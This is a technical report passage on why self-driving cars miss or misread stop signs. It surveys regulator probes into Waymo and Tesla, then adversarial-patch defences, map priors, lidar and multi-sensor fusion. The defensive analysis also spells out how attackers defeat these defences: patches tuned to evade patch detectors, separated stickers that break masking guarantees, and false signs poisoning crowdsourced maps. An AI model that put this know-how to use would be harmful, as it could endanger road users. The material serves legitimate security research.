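When a car drives through a stop sign, its camera system may have missed the sign, or it may have recognised the sign but the car still didn't stop properly. The display, the car's logs and any slowing before the sign can help an investigator tell which happened.

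The clearest recent example of the second kind involves the folding stop signs on school buses. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the defect could make a car pass a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm "after initially slowing or stopping". In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

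The initial stop suggests that the car detected a reason to wait and then wrongly decided to continue. But it may have stopped for the flashing lights, the bus or the student rather than the stop arm. A tester could separate these cues on a closed track by showing it the bus with only the lights on, only the arm extended, and both together.

In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began reviewing whether the recall had worked, in a review covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars in November 2025. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is investigating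 separately.

Stumpf mentions that Tesla earlier recalled about 54,000 cars because they rolled through stop signs. A car that slows for a stop sign before rolling past has probably recognised it, so this also looks like a failure to obey the sign.

The closest current investigation into missed objects concerns Tesla's self-driving software in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the inquiry to a more serious stage, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The regulator is examining nine crashes in which the cameras didn't detect road hazards in conditions such as fog and the software failed to alert the driver quickly, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla says newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. The article doesn't mention stop signs.

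In October 2026, NHTSA also began looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in school zones. The claims come from one formal report and three social media reports, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. Investigators would need the logs to tell whether the cars missed the signs, misread them, or read them correctly and sped anyway.

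## Hardening the image recognition

A manufacturer can make the recognition software harder to fool by retraining the model on attacked images, removing suspicious areas from each frame, running the model on many partly masked copies of the frame, or comparing outputs that should agree. These methods supplement the training on covered signs and the infrared filters described earlier.

### How good a defence has to be

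The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in production cars makes hiding attacks easier to stop than appearing attacks, because the car needs only one correct detection in time to brake, while a defence against appearing attacks has to stop every false detection.

If an approach has five independent memory segments and a defence cuts an attack's success in each segment from 90% to 50%, then by the earlier formulas a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches instead of 59%. An appearing attack still succeeds in 97%, down from almost 100%. To reduce the appearing attack's success to 3%, the defence would have to stop the false sign in 99.4% of segments.

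The 3% for hiding is optimistic, because segments are rarely independent. At worst, the attack would still hide the sign in 50% of approaches.

### Adversarial training with patches

In adversarial training, the software takes each image x with correct output y, searches for the patch δ that increases the model's error L the most, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x with δ), y)]

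All the extra work happens before the model goes into a car, so recognition is no slower afterwards.

*REAP* tested this on 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photos. For each sign, the researchers tilted a digital patch to match the sign's angle and adjusted its contrast and brightness to match the light in the photo. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photos of real signs, with and without a printed patch.

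They then attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. The attacker had full access to each model, including the retrained versions, but had to use one patch for all signs of the same type. On a 36-inch stop sign, the three patch sizes would cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the face. The table gives the share of signs that each detector failed to recognise, before and after adversarial training:

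| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% → 3.1% | 18.5% → 21.0% | 14.1% → 9.4% |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% → 3.8% | 33.7% → 22.5% | 32.0% → 1.8% |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% → 6.1% | 42.7% → 27.1% | 35.4% → 1.2% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% → 13.9% | 72.8% → 57.7% | 62.8% → 3.6% |

Retraining almost cancelled the effect of the smallest patch on Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, but YOLOF still failed on more than half the signs with two large patches. Oddly, the retrained DINO did better with a patch than without one. The researchers suspect that it overfitted to some of the training patches. If it learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, it could be more vulnerable to appearing attacks, which they didn't test.

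It is unclear whether the defense lowers average precision on clean signs. The paper's conclusion reports a drop of about 5 points, but its main results show no drop for any of the three detectors. The 5-point figure may come from an earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler benchmark with signs grouped by shape and size.

The researchers also tried a stronger attack on that simpler benchmark, computing a separate 10 × 10 inch patch for each sign. It succeeded on 16% of signs with the retrained Faster R-CNN, 28% with YOLOF and 3% with DINO. The rate for DINO is the best result of one search method, and a better search might find patches that work more often, although the paper calls the rate an upper bound for every attacker it considers. The researchers want further work before anyone has full confidence in the defence.

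### Why simpler tests overstate the attacks

Many earlier studies pasted a patch onto a drawing of a sign and put the drawing on random backgrounds. *REAP* repeated this kind of test and compared it with patches on real signs. These are the success rates of the 10 × 10 inch patch, counting only signs that the detector had recognised without it:

| Detector | Drawn sign | Real sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
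| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, retrained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, retrained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, retrained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

A tester who used only drawn signs would have concluded that retraining left YOLOF almost defenceless. The size of the error varied between types of sign with no clear pattern, so a tester can't correct results from drawn signs by dividing them by a fixed number. Lighting explains part of the gap. When the researchers left out the brightness and contrast adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

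The paper's conclusion that patch attacks are weaker than people had believed is fair for small patches, but two 10 × 20 inch patches still worked on 82–86% of real signs when the detector had no defence. The attacker also had only 5 to 50 sample photos for each patch, and the patch had to work on signs everywhere. Someone who wants to hide the stop sign at one junction can instead photograph that sign and compute a patch for it alone.

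### Finding and removing the patch

Another approach is to find the patch in the image and blank it out before the detector runs. In Segment and Complete, a network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The method then extends the marked area to a complete shape, in case the network found only part of the patch.

If a sticker covers a quarter of a stop sign's face, removing it from the image leaves the detector to recognise the sign from the remaining three quarters, as it would if snow covered that part. Removing a false sign is simpler because the detector doesn't need to recognise anything behind it.

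The attacker can respond by making the patch hard to find. An adaptive attack minimises

J + μS

where J is low when the detector makes the intended mistake, S is the patch finder's confidence that it has found a patch, and μ sets the balance between them. A patch that resembles ordinary graffiti or advertising may have a low S to begin with.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested three removal methods against their disguised false signs. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard, which uses an extra detector to find patches, and 58% of the time against Segment and Complete. NutNet, which looks for areas that differ statistically from normal images, reduced the rate to 44%, but with it the recognition system detected only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the system detected 97% of genuine signs, but NAPGuard probably did very little to stop the attack, because the attack's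 average success rate in the team's physical tests was also 83%.

These were the team's existing false signs, apparently not recomputed to evade each defence, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often. Even the existing signs would be enough to fool a car that remembers signs it has detected. If an approach has five independent segments, a 58% success rate in each means the car detects a false stop sign at least once in 99% of approaches, and a 44% rate means it does so in 94%.

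The team had a similar problem with simpler filters: JPEG compression, added noise, two kinds of smoothing and a reduction in the number of colours. At high strength, all except the colour reduction stopped some attacks but also made the detector worse at its normal job.

### PatchCleanser: masking with a proof

A removal method fails when it can't find the patch. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the search by covering each part of the image in turn with a blank mask, so that one of the masks will hide the patch wherever it is. It is then difficult to work out which of the resulting classifications came from the image with the patch hidden.

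Here is a small invented example. Divide a cropped stop sign into 12 columns, and suppose that a sticker can be at most two columns wide. Four masks, each four columns wide, are enough to hide any such sticker completely. The attacker puts the sticker on columns 5 and 6, and the classifier labels each masked image:

| Mask | Columns hidden | Sticker | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1–4 | Visible | Speed limit |
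| B | 4–7 | Hidden | Stop |
| C | 7–10 | Visible | Speed limit |
| D | 9–12 | Visible | Speed limit |

A majority vote would choose the wrong label. PatchCleanser instead checks each mask whose result differs from the majority, which here is only B. It keeps B in place, adds each of the four masks in turn, and runs the classifier each time. B still hides the sticker, so if the classifier can recognise the sign with two masks on it, it outputs "stop" all four times. Because all four results agree, PatchCleanser returns "stop".

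The attacker might try to exploit this rule by making the wrong label the minority. Suppose mask A gives "speed limit" and the other three masks give "stop". The software keeps A in place and adds each of the others in turn. Together, A and B cover the sticker, so the classifier outputs "stop". The labels no longer agree, so the software rejects "speed limit" and returns the majority label, "stop".

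The proof depends on two conditions: some mask hides the whole sticker, and the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The software can return a label in only three ways:

- All the first-round answers agree. One of them came from the mask that hides the sticker, so the shared label must be correct.
- A minority answer survives the second round. One of the second masks always hides the sticker and produces the correct label, so a wrong label can't be unanimous.
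- No minority answer survives, and the software returns the majority label. If the correct label had been in the minority, the mask that hides the sticker would have survived the second round. The correct label must therefore be the majority.

The proof allows any pattern on the sticker, so it holds however much the attacker knows. A tester can certify a clean test image by trying every pair of masks on it, and the certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. This estimates how often the defence would hold on similar images. It doesn't guarantee any particular answer on the road, where the software doesn't know the correct label and so can't check whether the second condition holds for the sign ahead.

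### Accuracy and running time

In two dimensions, the masks are rectangles. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks along each side, s is 33 and m is 64. The software then uses 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

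With these settings, the best version of PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly on ImageNet, a general collection with 1,000 classes. The same classifier without the defence scored 84.8%. Certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1% on ImageNet and 96.4% on an easier set with ten classes. The team tested PatchCleanser on six image collections, but none is a traffic-sign dataset.

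Delay is a more serious problem for a car. Processing one image took 672 milliseconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels 10.5 metres. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified accuracy to 44.3%. These times were measured on 2021 hardware, and splitting the work across several processors could shorten them.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give one image several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art in certified defences for single-label classifiers. An older masking method, Minority Reports, raises an alarm when the answers disagree but doesn't recover the right label. This is an easier task, so it certified up to 74.3% of the ImageNet images against the same patch. An attacker can set off the alarm continually, but a car could at least slow down in response.

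### What breaks the guarantee

Two separated stickers can defeat this masking defense. In the 12-column example, if one sticker is on column 2 and another is on column 11, mask A hides the first and mask D hides the second, but no mask hides both. The classifier may then answer "speed limit" all four times, and because the answers agree, the software accepts the wrong answer without a second round. The best-known RP2 tests used separate rectangular stickers like these.

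The masks can also fail to cover a sticker that is slightly larger than expected. One that covers columns 3 to 5 is only one column too wide, but neither A nor B covers all of it. Shape matters as well as area. Ji and colleagues compute patches that follow the outline of a sign, and covering a thin ring around the edge would require a mask as large as the whole sign.

The defender can prepare for such cases, but doing so lowers certified accuracy. For two patches, the software has to use every pair of masks in the first round, and certification has to cover every combination of four masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Preparing for any rectangle that covers 1% of the image lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

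Realistic stickers are also much larger than these patches. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch covering a quarter of the image, certified accuracy fell to 20.5%. By the formula above, each mask then covers about a third of the image, and two masks can hide up to 65% of it. Recognition was poor at that level of coverage in the earlier tests with partly covered signs. A classifier trained on a few dozen types of sign might cope better than one with 1,000 general classes, but a tester would have to measure this.

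The proof also covers only changes inside the patch, so it doesn't apply to a projection or shadow across the whole face.

### ObjectSeeker: masking a whole frame

PatchCleanser needs a cropped sign, so it can't help if the detector never finds the sign. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applies masking to detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the frame. For each line, it blanks one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This makes 120 masked frames, plus the original.

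The method can be used without knowing the size or shape of the patch. If a line passes through the sign with the whole patch on one side, one of the masked frames hides the patch and leaves part of the sign visible. The detector may recognise the sign from that part.

Many masked frames will show the same sign, so the software has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker use this step to remove the real sign. It discards a box from a masked frame only if a box with the same label from the original frame covers more than 60% of it. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap and adds them to the output.

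To certify a sign, the tester goes through every possible position of the patch. For each one, some masked frame that hides the patch must produce a box for which

(0.6 × area of the box − area of the box outside the sign) / area of the sign > T

T is the share of the sign that the final box must cover. Suppose the sign fills a box of 50 × 50 pixels and the detector finds its right half, a box of 25 × 50 pixels. The result is 0.6 × 1,250 / 2,500 = 0.3, so the final output is certain to include a correctly labelled box that covers at least 30% of the sign. The software discards the half-box only if another box covers more than 60% of it, and 60% of the half is 30% of the sign.

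Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point. The certified results depend heavily on where the patch is. On COCO, with a patch covering 1% of the image and T set to zero, the software certified 41.5% of objects when the patch was far from them, but only 15.5% when it could lie on the object itself, as a sticker on a stop sign does.

These results are weak evidence about how well a distant sign would be recognised. The tested patch, at 1% of a 1,920 × 1,080 frame, covers about 20,700 pixels. In the earlier example, the face of a stop sign at 40 metres covers only about 1,200, so the patch would hide it completely. A smaller sticker would leave more of the sign to recognise, but the lines are also far apart relative to the sign. Vertical lines are 62 pixels apart and the sign is 38 pixels wide, so a vertical line crosses it in only about 61% of positions, although at least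 one horizontal line always does.

Even then, the whole sticker has to be on one side of a line. Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLO with one sticker at the top of the sign and another at the bottom. A horizontal line between them leaves one visible, and a vertical line through the middle cuts both. The ObjectSeeker paper reports a test of combined masks against two small patches. On 200 images from another collection, the method certified only 5.1% of objects with the patches on the object, and the test covered only a sample of the possible positions.

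Running a detector 121 times for each frame takes a lot of computation. With eight graphics processors and other improvements, the team reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image, fast enough for 25 frames a second. They also suggest protecting only some of the frames, which would suit a car with sign memory because a single detection is enough. But a car at 35 mph takes 0.9 seconds to get from 50 metres away to its normal braking point at 36 metres. Protecting every tenth frame at 20 frames a second would give it only one or two protected frames in that time.

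ObjectSeeker defends only against hiding attacks, and it may make appearing attacks easier. It keeps every box from the original frame and adds more from the masked frames, so a false stop sign has more chances to be detected. The software requires higher confidence for boxes from masked frames, which should limit this risk.

### Agreement between frames

Accepting a sign only after it has appeared in several frames takes almost no computing time and reduces false detections, but it also makes the system miss more real signs.

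Suppose the detector reports a stop sign in 20% of frames, either because a sticker hides a real sign in the other 80% or because a poster fools the detector in that 20%. Over ten independent frames, a rule that requires at least one detection accepts the sign 89% of the time, and a rule that requires at least five accepts it 3% of the time. The stricter rule rejects nearly all the false signs but also nearly all the real signs with stickers, because both are detected at the same rate.

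Requiring agreement across frames is most useful against brief errors, such as a stop sign flashed on a screen for an eighth of a second. A printed pattern that fools the recognition system throughout the approach will pass this check. More frames can't separate a correct reading from a consistently wrong one unless something else differs between them, such as how the apparent size changes as the car approaches. A map record could also help.

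### Agreement between shape, colour and text

Detectors and people rely on different parts of a stop sign, and a defence can make use of the difference. Ma and colleagues generated false stop signs with one feature missing, then showed them to a recognition model and to 100 people:

| Missing feature | Model reports a stop sign | People report a stop sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
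| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |

The text mattered least to the model and most to people. The team therefore suggests training models to give it more weight. An attacker would then have to put the word "STOP" on a false sign, which people would be more likely to notice. In a separate survey of 121 participants, 68% thought that pictures from an older attack showed a real stop sign when the pictures included the word, compared with 26% when they didn't.

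ContraNet, an existing check, looks for a conflict between what an image seems to mean and the features that led to its label. It detected the team's false signs without text but missed those with text. People might not have been able to read the letters on some of the signs it missed, so an attacker may be able to evade the check without making the sign obvious.

A strict text check would also reject real signs. Snow or a sticker across the middle can hide the letters and leave the octagon clear. Distant signs are also hard to read, because the letters are only 13 pixels tall at 40 metres in the earlier example, or about 4 pixels if the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels. A car that waited until it could read the word might start braking too late. A safer system would brake gently when it detected the outline and use the text to decide whether to stop completely, although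 it would sometimes slow the car unnecessarily.

None of the tests described here tried adversarial training, patch removal, masking or ContraNet in a moving car. Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past false speed limit and "children crossing" signs, and the cars displayed the false signs in 97% of runs. Both cars used their manufacturers' software, so the result shows that its built-in protection was inadequate, but not whether any of the added defences would have helped.

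## Adding a map and other sensors

A printed sticker changes how a stop sign looks to a camera, but it doesn't change a map's record of the sign or the metal plate that a lidar detects. This is a good reason to expect a map or lidar to provide some protection. However, the mapping and lidar experiments described here used ordinary signs, so they don't measure how much.

### Finding a stored sign in the image

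To use a map prior, the car has to work out where the stored sign should appear in the camera image. The map gives the sign's type and position, and the car estimates its own position and heading. A sign X metres ahead of the camera and Y metres to the side should appear fY/X pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a sign 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right should be 150 pixels right of centre.

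If the car's estimated position is one metre off sideways, the predicted point moves by 50 pixels, more than the sign's 38-pixel width. A one-degree heading error moves it by another 35 pixels. A one-metre error along the road moves it by only about 4 pixels, but makes the car stop a metre too early or too late. Ordinary GPS can be several metres off, so the car usually has to refine its position by matching nearby landmarks to the map.

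The software then tries to match each detection with a nearby stored sign of the same type. If a detection has no match, the sign may be new or temporary, or the detection may be a mistake. A stored sign may also go unmatched because it is no longer there or because the camera missed it. If the software allows matches that are too far apart, it can confuse the stop sign that applies to the car with the one for a side street.

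A map of the lanes can also help decide whether a sign applies to the car. Lazar and colleagues first selected every sign within 5 metres of a lane, and only 54% of the selected signs were relevant. When they also required the sign to lie inside an outline drawn from the lanes, the share rose to 64%. Each rule found 89% of the relevant signs.

### How developers build and update their maps

Waymo's maps include stop signs. According to Waymo (2020), staff drive sensor-equipped cars down every street, turn the lidar data into a map and test it before sharing it with the fleet. The cars then compare the map with live sensor data and upload any changes, some of which the mapping team checks. Waymo doesn't explain in that source what a car does when the map shows a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect.

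Mobileye gets its map data from its customers' cars. Its *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* describes how the cars' cameras identify traffic signs, lane markings, poles and other landmarks, and how the cars send back the coordinates in a compact form. Mobileye has said that more than 1.5 million vehicles contribute data, and it uses the map for both driver assistance and driverless cars.

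Waymo's map is probably more independent of the car's camera than Mobileye's. Waymo starts from lidar scans and adds its own checks. Mobileye builds its map with cameras similar to those that read the signs, so an attack that hides a sign from the cameras might also remove it from the map.

A report from one car is weak evidence that a sign has changed. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, warns that a single car's limited view can lead to false detections of change. For example, a parked lorry could hide a sign and make it seem to have been removed. The survey also covers methods that combine several drives.

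In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) used simulations to estimate how many cars are needed to update a map. They simulated a 1.2 km stretch of urban road with 33 signs. Each car missed 10% of the signs and misread 5% of those it detected, rates the researchers consider typical. The cars' position estimates were also off by a few metres. A central system grouped their detections by sign type and then by position.

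The map's F1 score rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. The score combines the share of real signs that the map includes with the share of mapped signs that are real. Beyond about 30 cars, only the accuracy of the signs' positions kept improving. At a quiet junction where three suitable cars pass each day, collecting 30 reports would take ten days.

In a separate comparison, even the best method made mistakes with 50 cars. Its scores correspond to finding 29 of the 33 signs and adding two that didn't exist. Random misses can't explain the four missing signs, because 50 cars would almost never all miss the same one. The method probably merged or misplaced some detections.

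The simulation also made each car's misses independent, which isn't realistic for an altered sign. Suppose a map deletes a sign when at least three of the last five cars fail to detect it. If each car misses an ordinary sign 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong deletion is under 1%. If a sticker hides the sign from each car 80% of the time, the chance is 94%, and a larger fleet would bring it closer to 100%. It would be safer to require separate evidence before deleting a stop sign, such as a lidar scan that shows no plate there.

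### Tesla's maps and the driveway test

In May 2020, a Tesla owner put a homemade stop sign in his driveway to answer people who claimed that his car located stop signs only from its map. The Model 3 showed the sign on its display, according to Tesmanian, a Tesla news site that used the test to argue against sceptics.

The test shows that the car could detect a stop sign without a map entry, but it doesn't rule out that the car sometimes used maps. According to Tesla's manual, the car's stop-sign control also uses GPS and map data, and is more accurate with the latest maps. In one case the manual describes, the car relies mainly on the map. It stops at a T-junction if the map shows that the road ends there, but it may not stop if the junction isn't on the map or has no stop sign or line. Owners have to connect the car to Wi-Fi to update the maps, so some cars will be using old ones.

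One homemade sign on a display is limited evidence, but other tests support it. The cars in the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues also recognised unaltered signs that were on no map. The billboard that made a Model 3 brake in 2021 is stronger evidence about Teslas, because it affected the car's movement.

None of these cases shows what a Tesla does when the camera misses a sign that is on the map. To find out, a tester could close a mapped junction to traffic, take down the sign and see whether the car still stops.

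### When the camera doesn't detect a mapped sign

If a map shows 1,000 stop signs and 980 are still in force, a camera that misses 5% of those will miss 49. It will also detect nothing at the 20 places where the sign is gone, for a total of 69. When the camera detects nothing at a mapped location, the probability that the sign is still in force is therefore 49/69, or about 0.71.

In general, if p is the probability that a mapped sign is still in force and m is the camera's miss rate, the probability after the camera detects nothing is

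P = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

This assumes that the camera never reports a sign that has gone, but a small false-detection rate would hardly change the result.

The value of p falls as the map gets older. If crews remove 2% of the signs each year, the formula gives these probabilities that the sign is still there:

| Camera's miss rate | Map 1 month old | Map 1 year old | Map 5 years old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
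| 1% | 86% | 33% | 9% |
| 5% | 97% | 71% | 32% |
| 10% | 98% | 83% | 48% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 96% | 82% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 89% |

The 2% is an assumption, and a realistic figure is hard to get from public data. *M3TR* (2024), a study of outdated maps, notes that real map changes are rare in public datasets and lack detailed labels, so researchers have to create artificial changes.

The more reliable the camera, the more strongly its failure to detect a mapped sign suggests that the sign is gone. This inference is reasonable for ordinary signs but dangerous for altered ones. A camera that misses 1% of ordinary signs might miss 90% of signs with an effective sticker. With a year-old map, software using the 1% miss rate would calculate a 33% chance that the sign is still there, while the correct figure for a stickered sign is 98%. The sticker would hide the sign from the camera and also cause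 the software to give too little weight to a correct map.

Repeated observations can make this worse. Suppose the camera has three chances to detect the sign, with a 5% miss rate each time. If the software treats the misses as independent, three in a row reduce the probability that the sign is there from 98% to 0.6%. But suppose 1% of signs have an alteration that makes the camera miss them 90% of the time. The correct probability after three misses is about 27%, because three misses are much more likely to come from an altered sign than from chance.

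This difference could decide whether the car stops. If running a real stop sign is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the probability of a sign is above about 1%. It would drive on at 0.6% and stop at 27%.

The miss rate should also depend on what the camera can see. If a lorry completely blocks the view of the sign's position, the miss rate is 100%. The missing detection then gives no information about whether the sign is there, so the probability should stay at 98%.

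### What lidar adds

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to each point they hit. US road signs must be retroreflective, so they usually appear much brighter than their surroundings in lidar data, as *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) explains. The brightness values depend on the lidar's model and calibration, so developers can't use the same brightness threshold for every lidar.

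The number of lidar points on a sign falls quickly with distance. If the pulses are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, about 50 hit a 76 cm stop sign at 40 metres, but only about eight hit it at 100 metres and two at 200 metres. The Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar used in the shuttle study, has only 16 rows of pulses, 2 degrees apart, so a stop sign beyond about 22 metres can fall between two rows.

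Fifty points are enough to show a flat, bright plate at about the right height, but too few to read the lettering. At 40 metres the points are 7 cm apart horizontally, but the strokes of the letters are about 4 cm wide. The octagon is also hard to distinguish from a circle, because its corners extend only about 3 cm beyond a circle of the same width. A lidar with a single infrared wavelength can't identify the sign's red colour.

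Lidar is more useful for measuring size and distance, so it could prevent the position errors that oversized signs seem to cause. It could also help the car reject a stop sign shown on a television or billboard, because the surface would be much larger than a sign and probably wouldn't be retroreflective. An attacker could get around this by putting up a full-size reflective octagon.

*Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a research review, reports that lidar is less sensitive than a camera to shadows, sunlight and darkness, but that the angle of a sign can affect how much light returns to the sensor.

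Lazar and colleagues measured how much lidar improved their sign detector. These are the average precision scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Size of sign in the image | Camera only | Camera and lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signs | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Under 32 × 32 pixels | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 32 to 96 pixels | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Over 96 pixels | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Lidar helped most with small signs, but the gains were modest. The researchers also trained a detector to locate signs in three dimensions. With a single lidar scan, it scored 0.65 within 50 metres but only 0.14 between 150 and 200 metres. Combining several scans raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.20, but the method used scans from later in the drive, which a moving car wouldn't have yet.

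The sensors also have to stay aligned. Lazar and colleagues found that small errors in calibration or timing could shift the lidar points away from the sign in the image. If a car is turning at 10 degrees a second and the two sensors take their readings 50 milliseconds apart, the error is about 17 pixels with the example camera, nearly half the width of a sign at 40 metres. Their final design lets the software correct some of this misalignment.

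### Would lidar stop a sticker attack?

The answer depends on how the system combines the sensors. The design by Lazar and colleagues relies mainly on the camera image and uses lidar as extra information. A sticker that changes the image enough might still fool it, and the scores above don't measure how often.

*Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an older design that uses lidar to find the sign's bright plate, then classifies that part of the camera image. A hiding attack on the camera's detector would fail because the lidar finds the sign. But the system would still depend on a classifier, which stickers such as RP2's might fool. According to the review, this design fails when something blocks the lidar's view or the sign is out of range.

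Lidar and a map can be used together to check for a stop sign without relying on the classifier. The map records where the sign should be, and the lidar checks whether a plate is still there. Suppose the lidar finds a plate 90% of the time when the sign is still standing and 5% of the time when it is gone. Finding a plate then raises the 71% probability from the earlier example to 98%, and finding none lowers it to about 20%. An ordinary sticker would have little effect on this check, although a large non-reflective one could reduce the plate's brightness. The plate would also still be there if a road crew had bagged the sign, so the lidar can't show whether the sign is in force.

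This proposal is based on how the sensors work, and its rates are invented. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that sign recognition still relies mainly on cameras, whereas obstacle detection can combine several sensors.

### Radar and extra cameras

Radar adds little because it can't detect print or colour. It measures the distance and speed of objects, and metal reflects radar waves well. But a radar with an angular resolution of 1 degree can't distinguish details smaller than about 70 cm at 40 metres, so a whole stop sign may look like a single point. A pole or a parked car can look similar. A flat plate also reflects radar waves like a mirror, so it may return little signal unless it faces the car directly.

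A second camera helps only if it fails in different situations from the first. If each camera misses a sign with probability m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two cameras each miss 10% of signs, the chance that both miss the same sign is 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5 and 10% if they always fail together. Two similar cameras behind the same windscreen, running the same model, would probably miss the same stickered signs.

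Cameras that differ from each other could do better. At 40 metres, a camera with twice the focal length would show the sign 76 pixels wide instead of 38, though it would also record the sticker in more detail. If only one camera has an infrared filter, an infrared attack should affect only the other. Different exposure times would make it harder for a flickering lamp to fool both cameras.

Two cameras can also measure distance. If they are 30 cm apart and each has a 2,000-pixel focal length, a sign 40 metres away is shifted sideways by 15 pixels between the two images. An error of half a pixel changes the distance estimate by only about 1.3 metres, so the car could tell a 30-inch sign from a 48-inch one.

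### Other traffic and roadside messages

Human drivers can usually read a stop sign that has an adversarial sticker on it, so a self-driving car can use their behaviour as evidence of a sign that its own camera system may misread. If the car ahead stops at an empty junction, it probably has a reason, such as a stop sign. If it drives through, that is weaker evidence that there is no sign, because some drivers ignore stop signs.

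Developers already use other vehicles' behaviour in related ways. At a green light, Tesla's system can follow the car ahead through the junction without asking the driver to confirm, if it detects the driver's hands on the wheel. Waymo's map includes the stop signs for crossing traffic, so its car can react if another vehicle is approaching one of those signs too fast to stop. This would help avoid a collision but wouldn't reveal a stop sign that applies to the Waymo car.

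A transmitter at the junction could also send the car a message that it has to stop. This would work when snow or a lorry hides the sign, and road crews could attach transmitters to temporary signs. But both the junction and the car would need the equipment. A digital signature could show that a message came from the road authority, but not that the authority had kept it up to date.

### When the sources disagree

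A car that uses both a map and a camera needs a rule for cases where they disagree. The simplest rules each fail in two of these four situations:

| Car stops if a sign is | Mapped sign hidden from camera | False sign, not on map | New or temporary sign | Removed sign, still on map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected by the camera | Runs the sign | Stops needlessly | Stops | Drives on |
| On the map | Stops | Drives on | Runs the sign | Stops needlessly |
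| In either source | Stops | Stops needlessly | Stops | Stops needlessly |
| In both sources | Runs the sign | Drives on | Runs the sign | Drives on |

Stopping whenever either source reports a stop sign is the only rule here that keeps the car from ever running a real one, but an unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision. The car could reduce this risk by slowing early and gently while it collects more evidence.

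The table assumes that the two sources fail independently. If a false sign fools enough passing cars, a crowdsourced map may add it, and cars will then stop even under the strictest rule. This is plausible, since Ma and colleagues' false signs fooled two production cars. Someone with access to the map database could add or delete signs over a much larger area without touching a real sign.

Adding sensors can also give attackers more targets. Wang and colleagues cite earlier attacks that jammed or falsified the signals received by lidar and radar. Ordinary conditions can also affect several sensors at once. A lorry can block the view of both the camera and the lidar, and thick snow can hide the sign's face from the camera and make the sign less reflective. At a mapped junction, the map's record of the sign would still be available in both cases.

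### Signs that no map contains

A map can't record the position of a stop sign that moves, such as those on the folding arms of school buses and the paddles that road workers hold. Both are usually about 45 cm wide in the United States, so at 40 metres they are about 23 pixels wide in the example camera's image. Lidar alone can't solve this problem, because a worker's paddle has "STOP" on one side and "SLOW" on the other, and its outline is the same from both sides.

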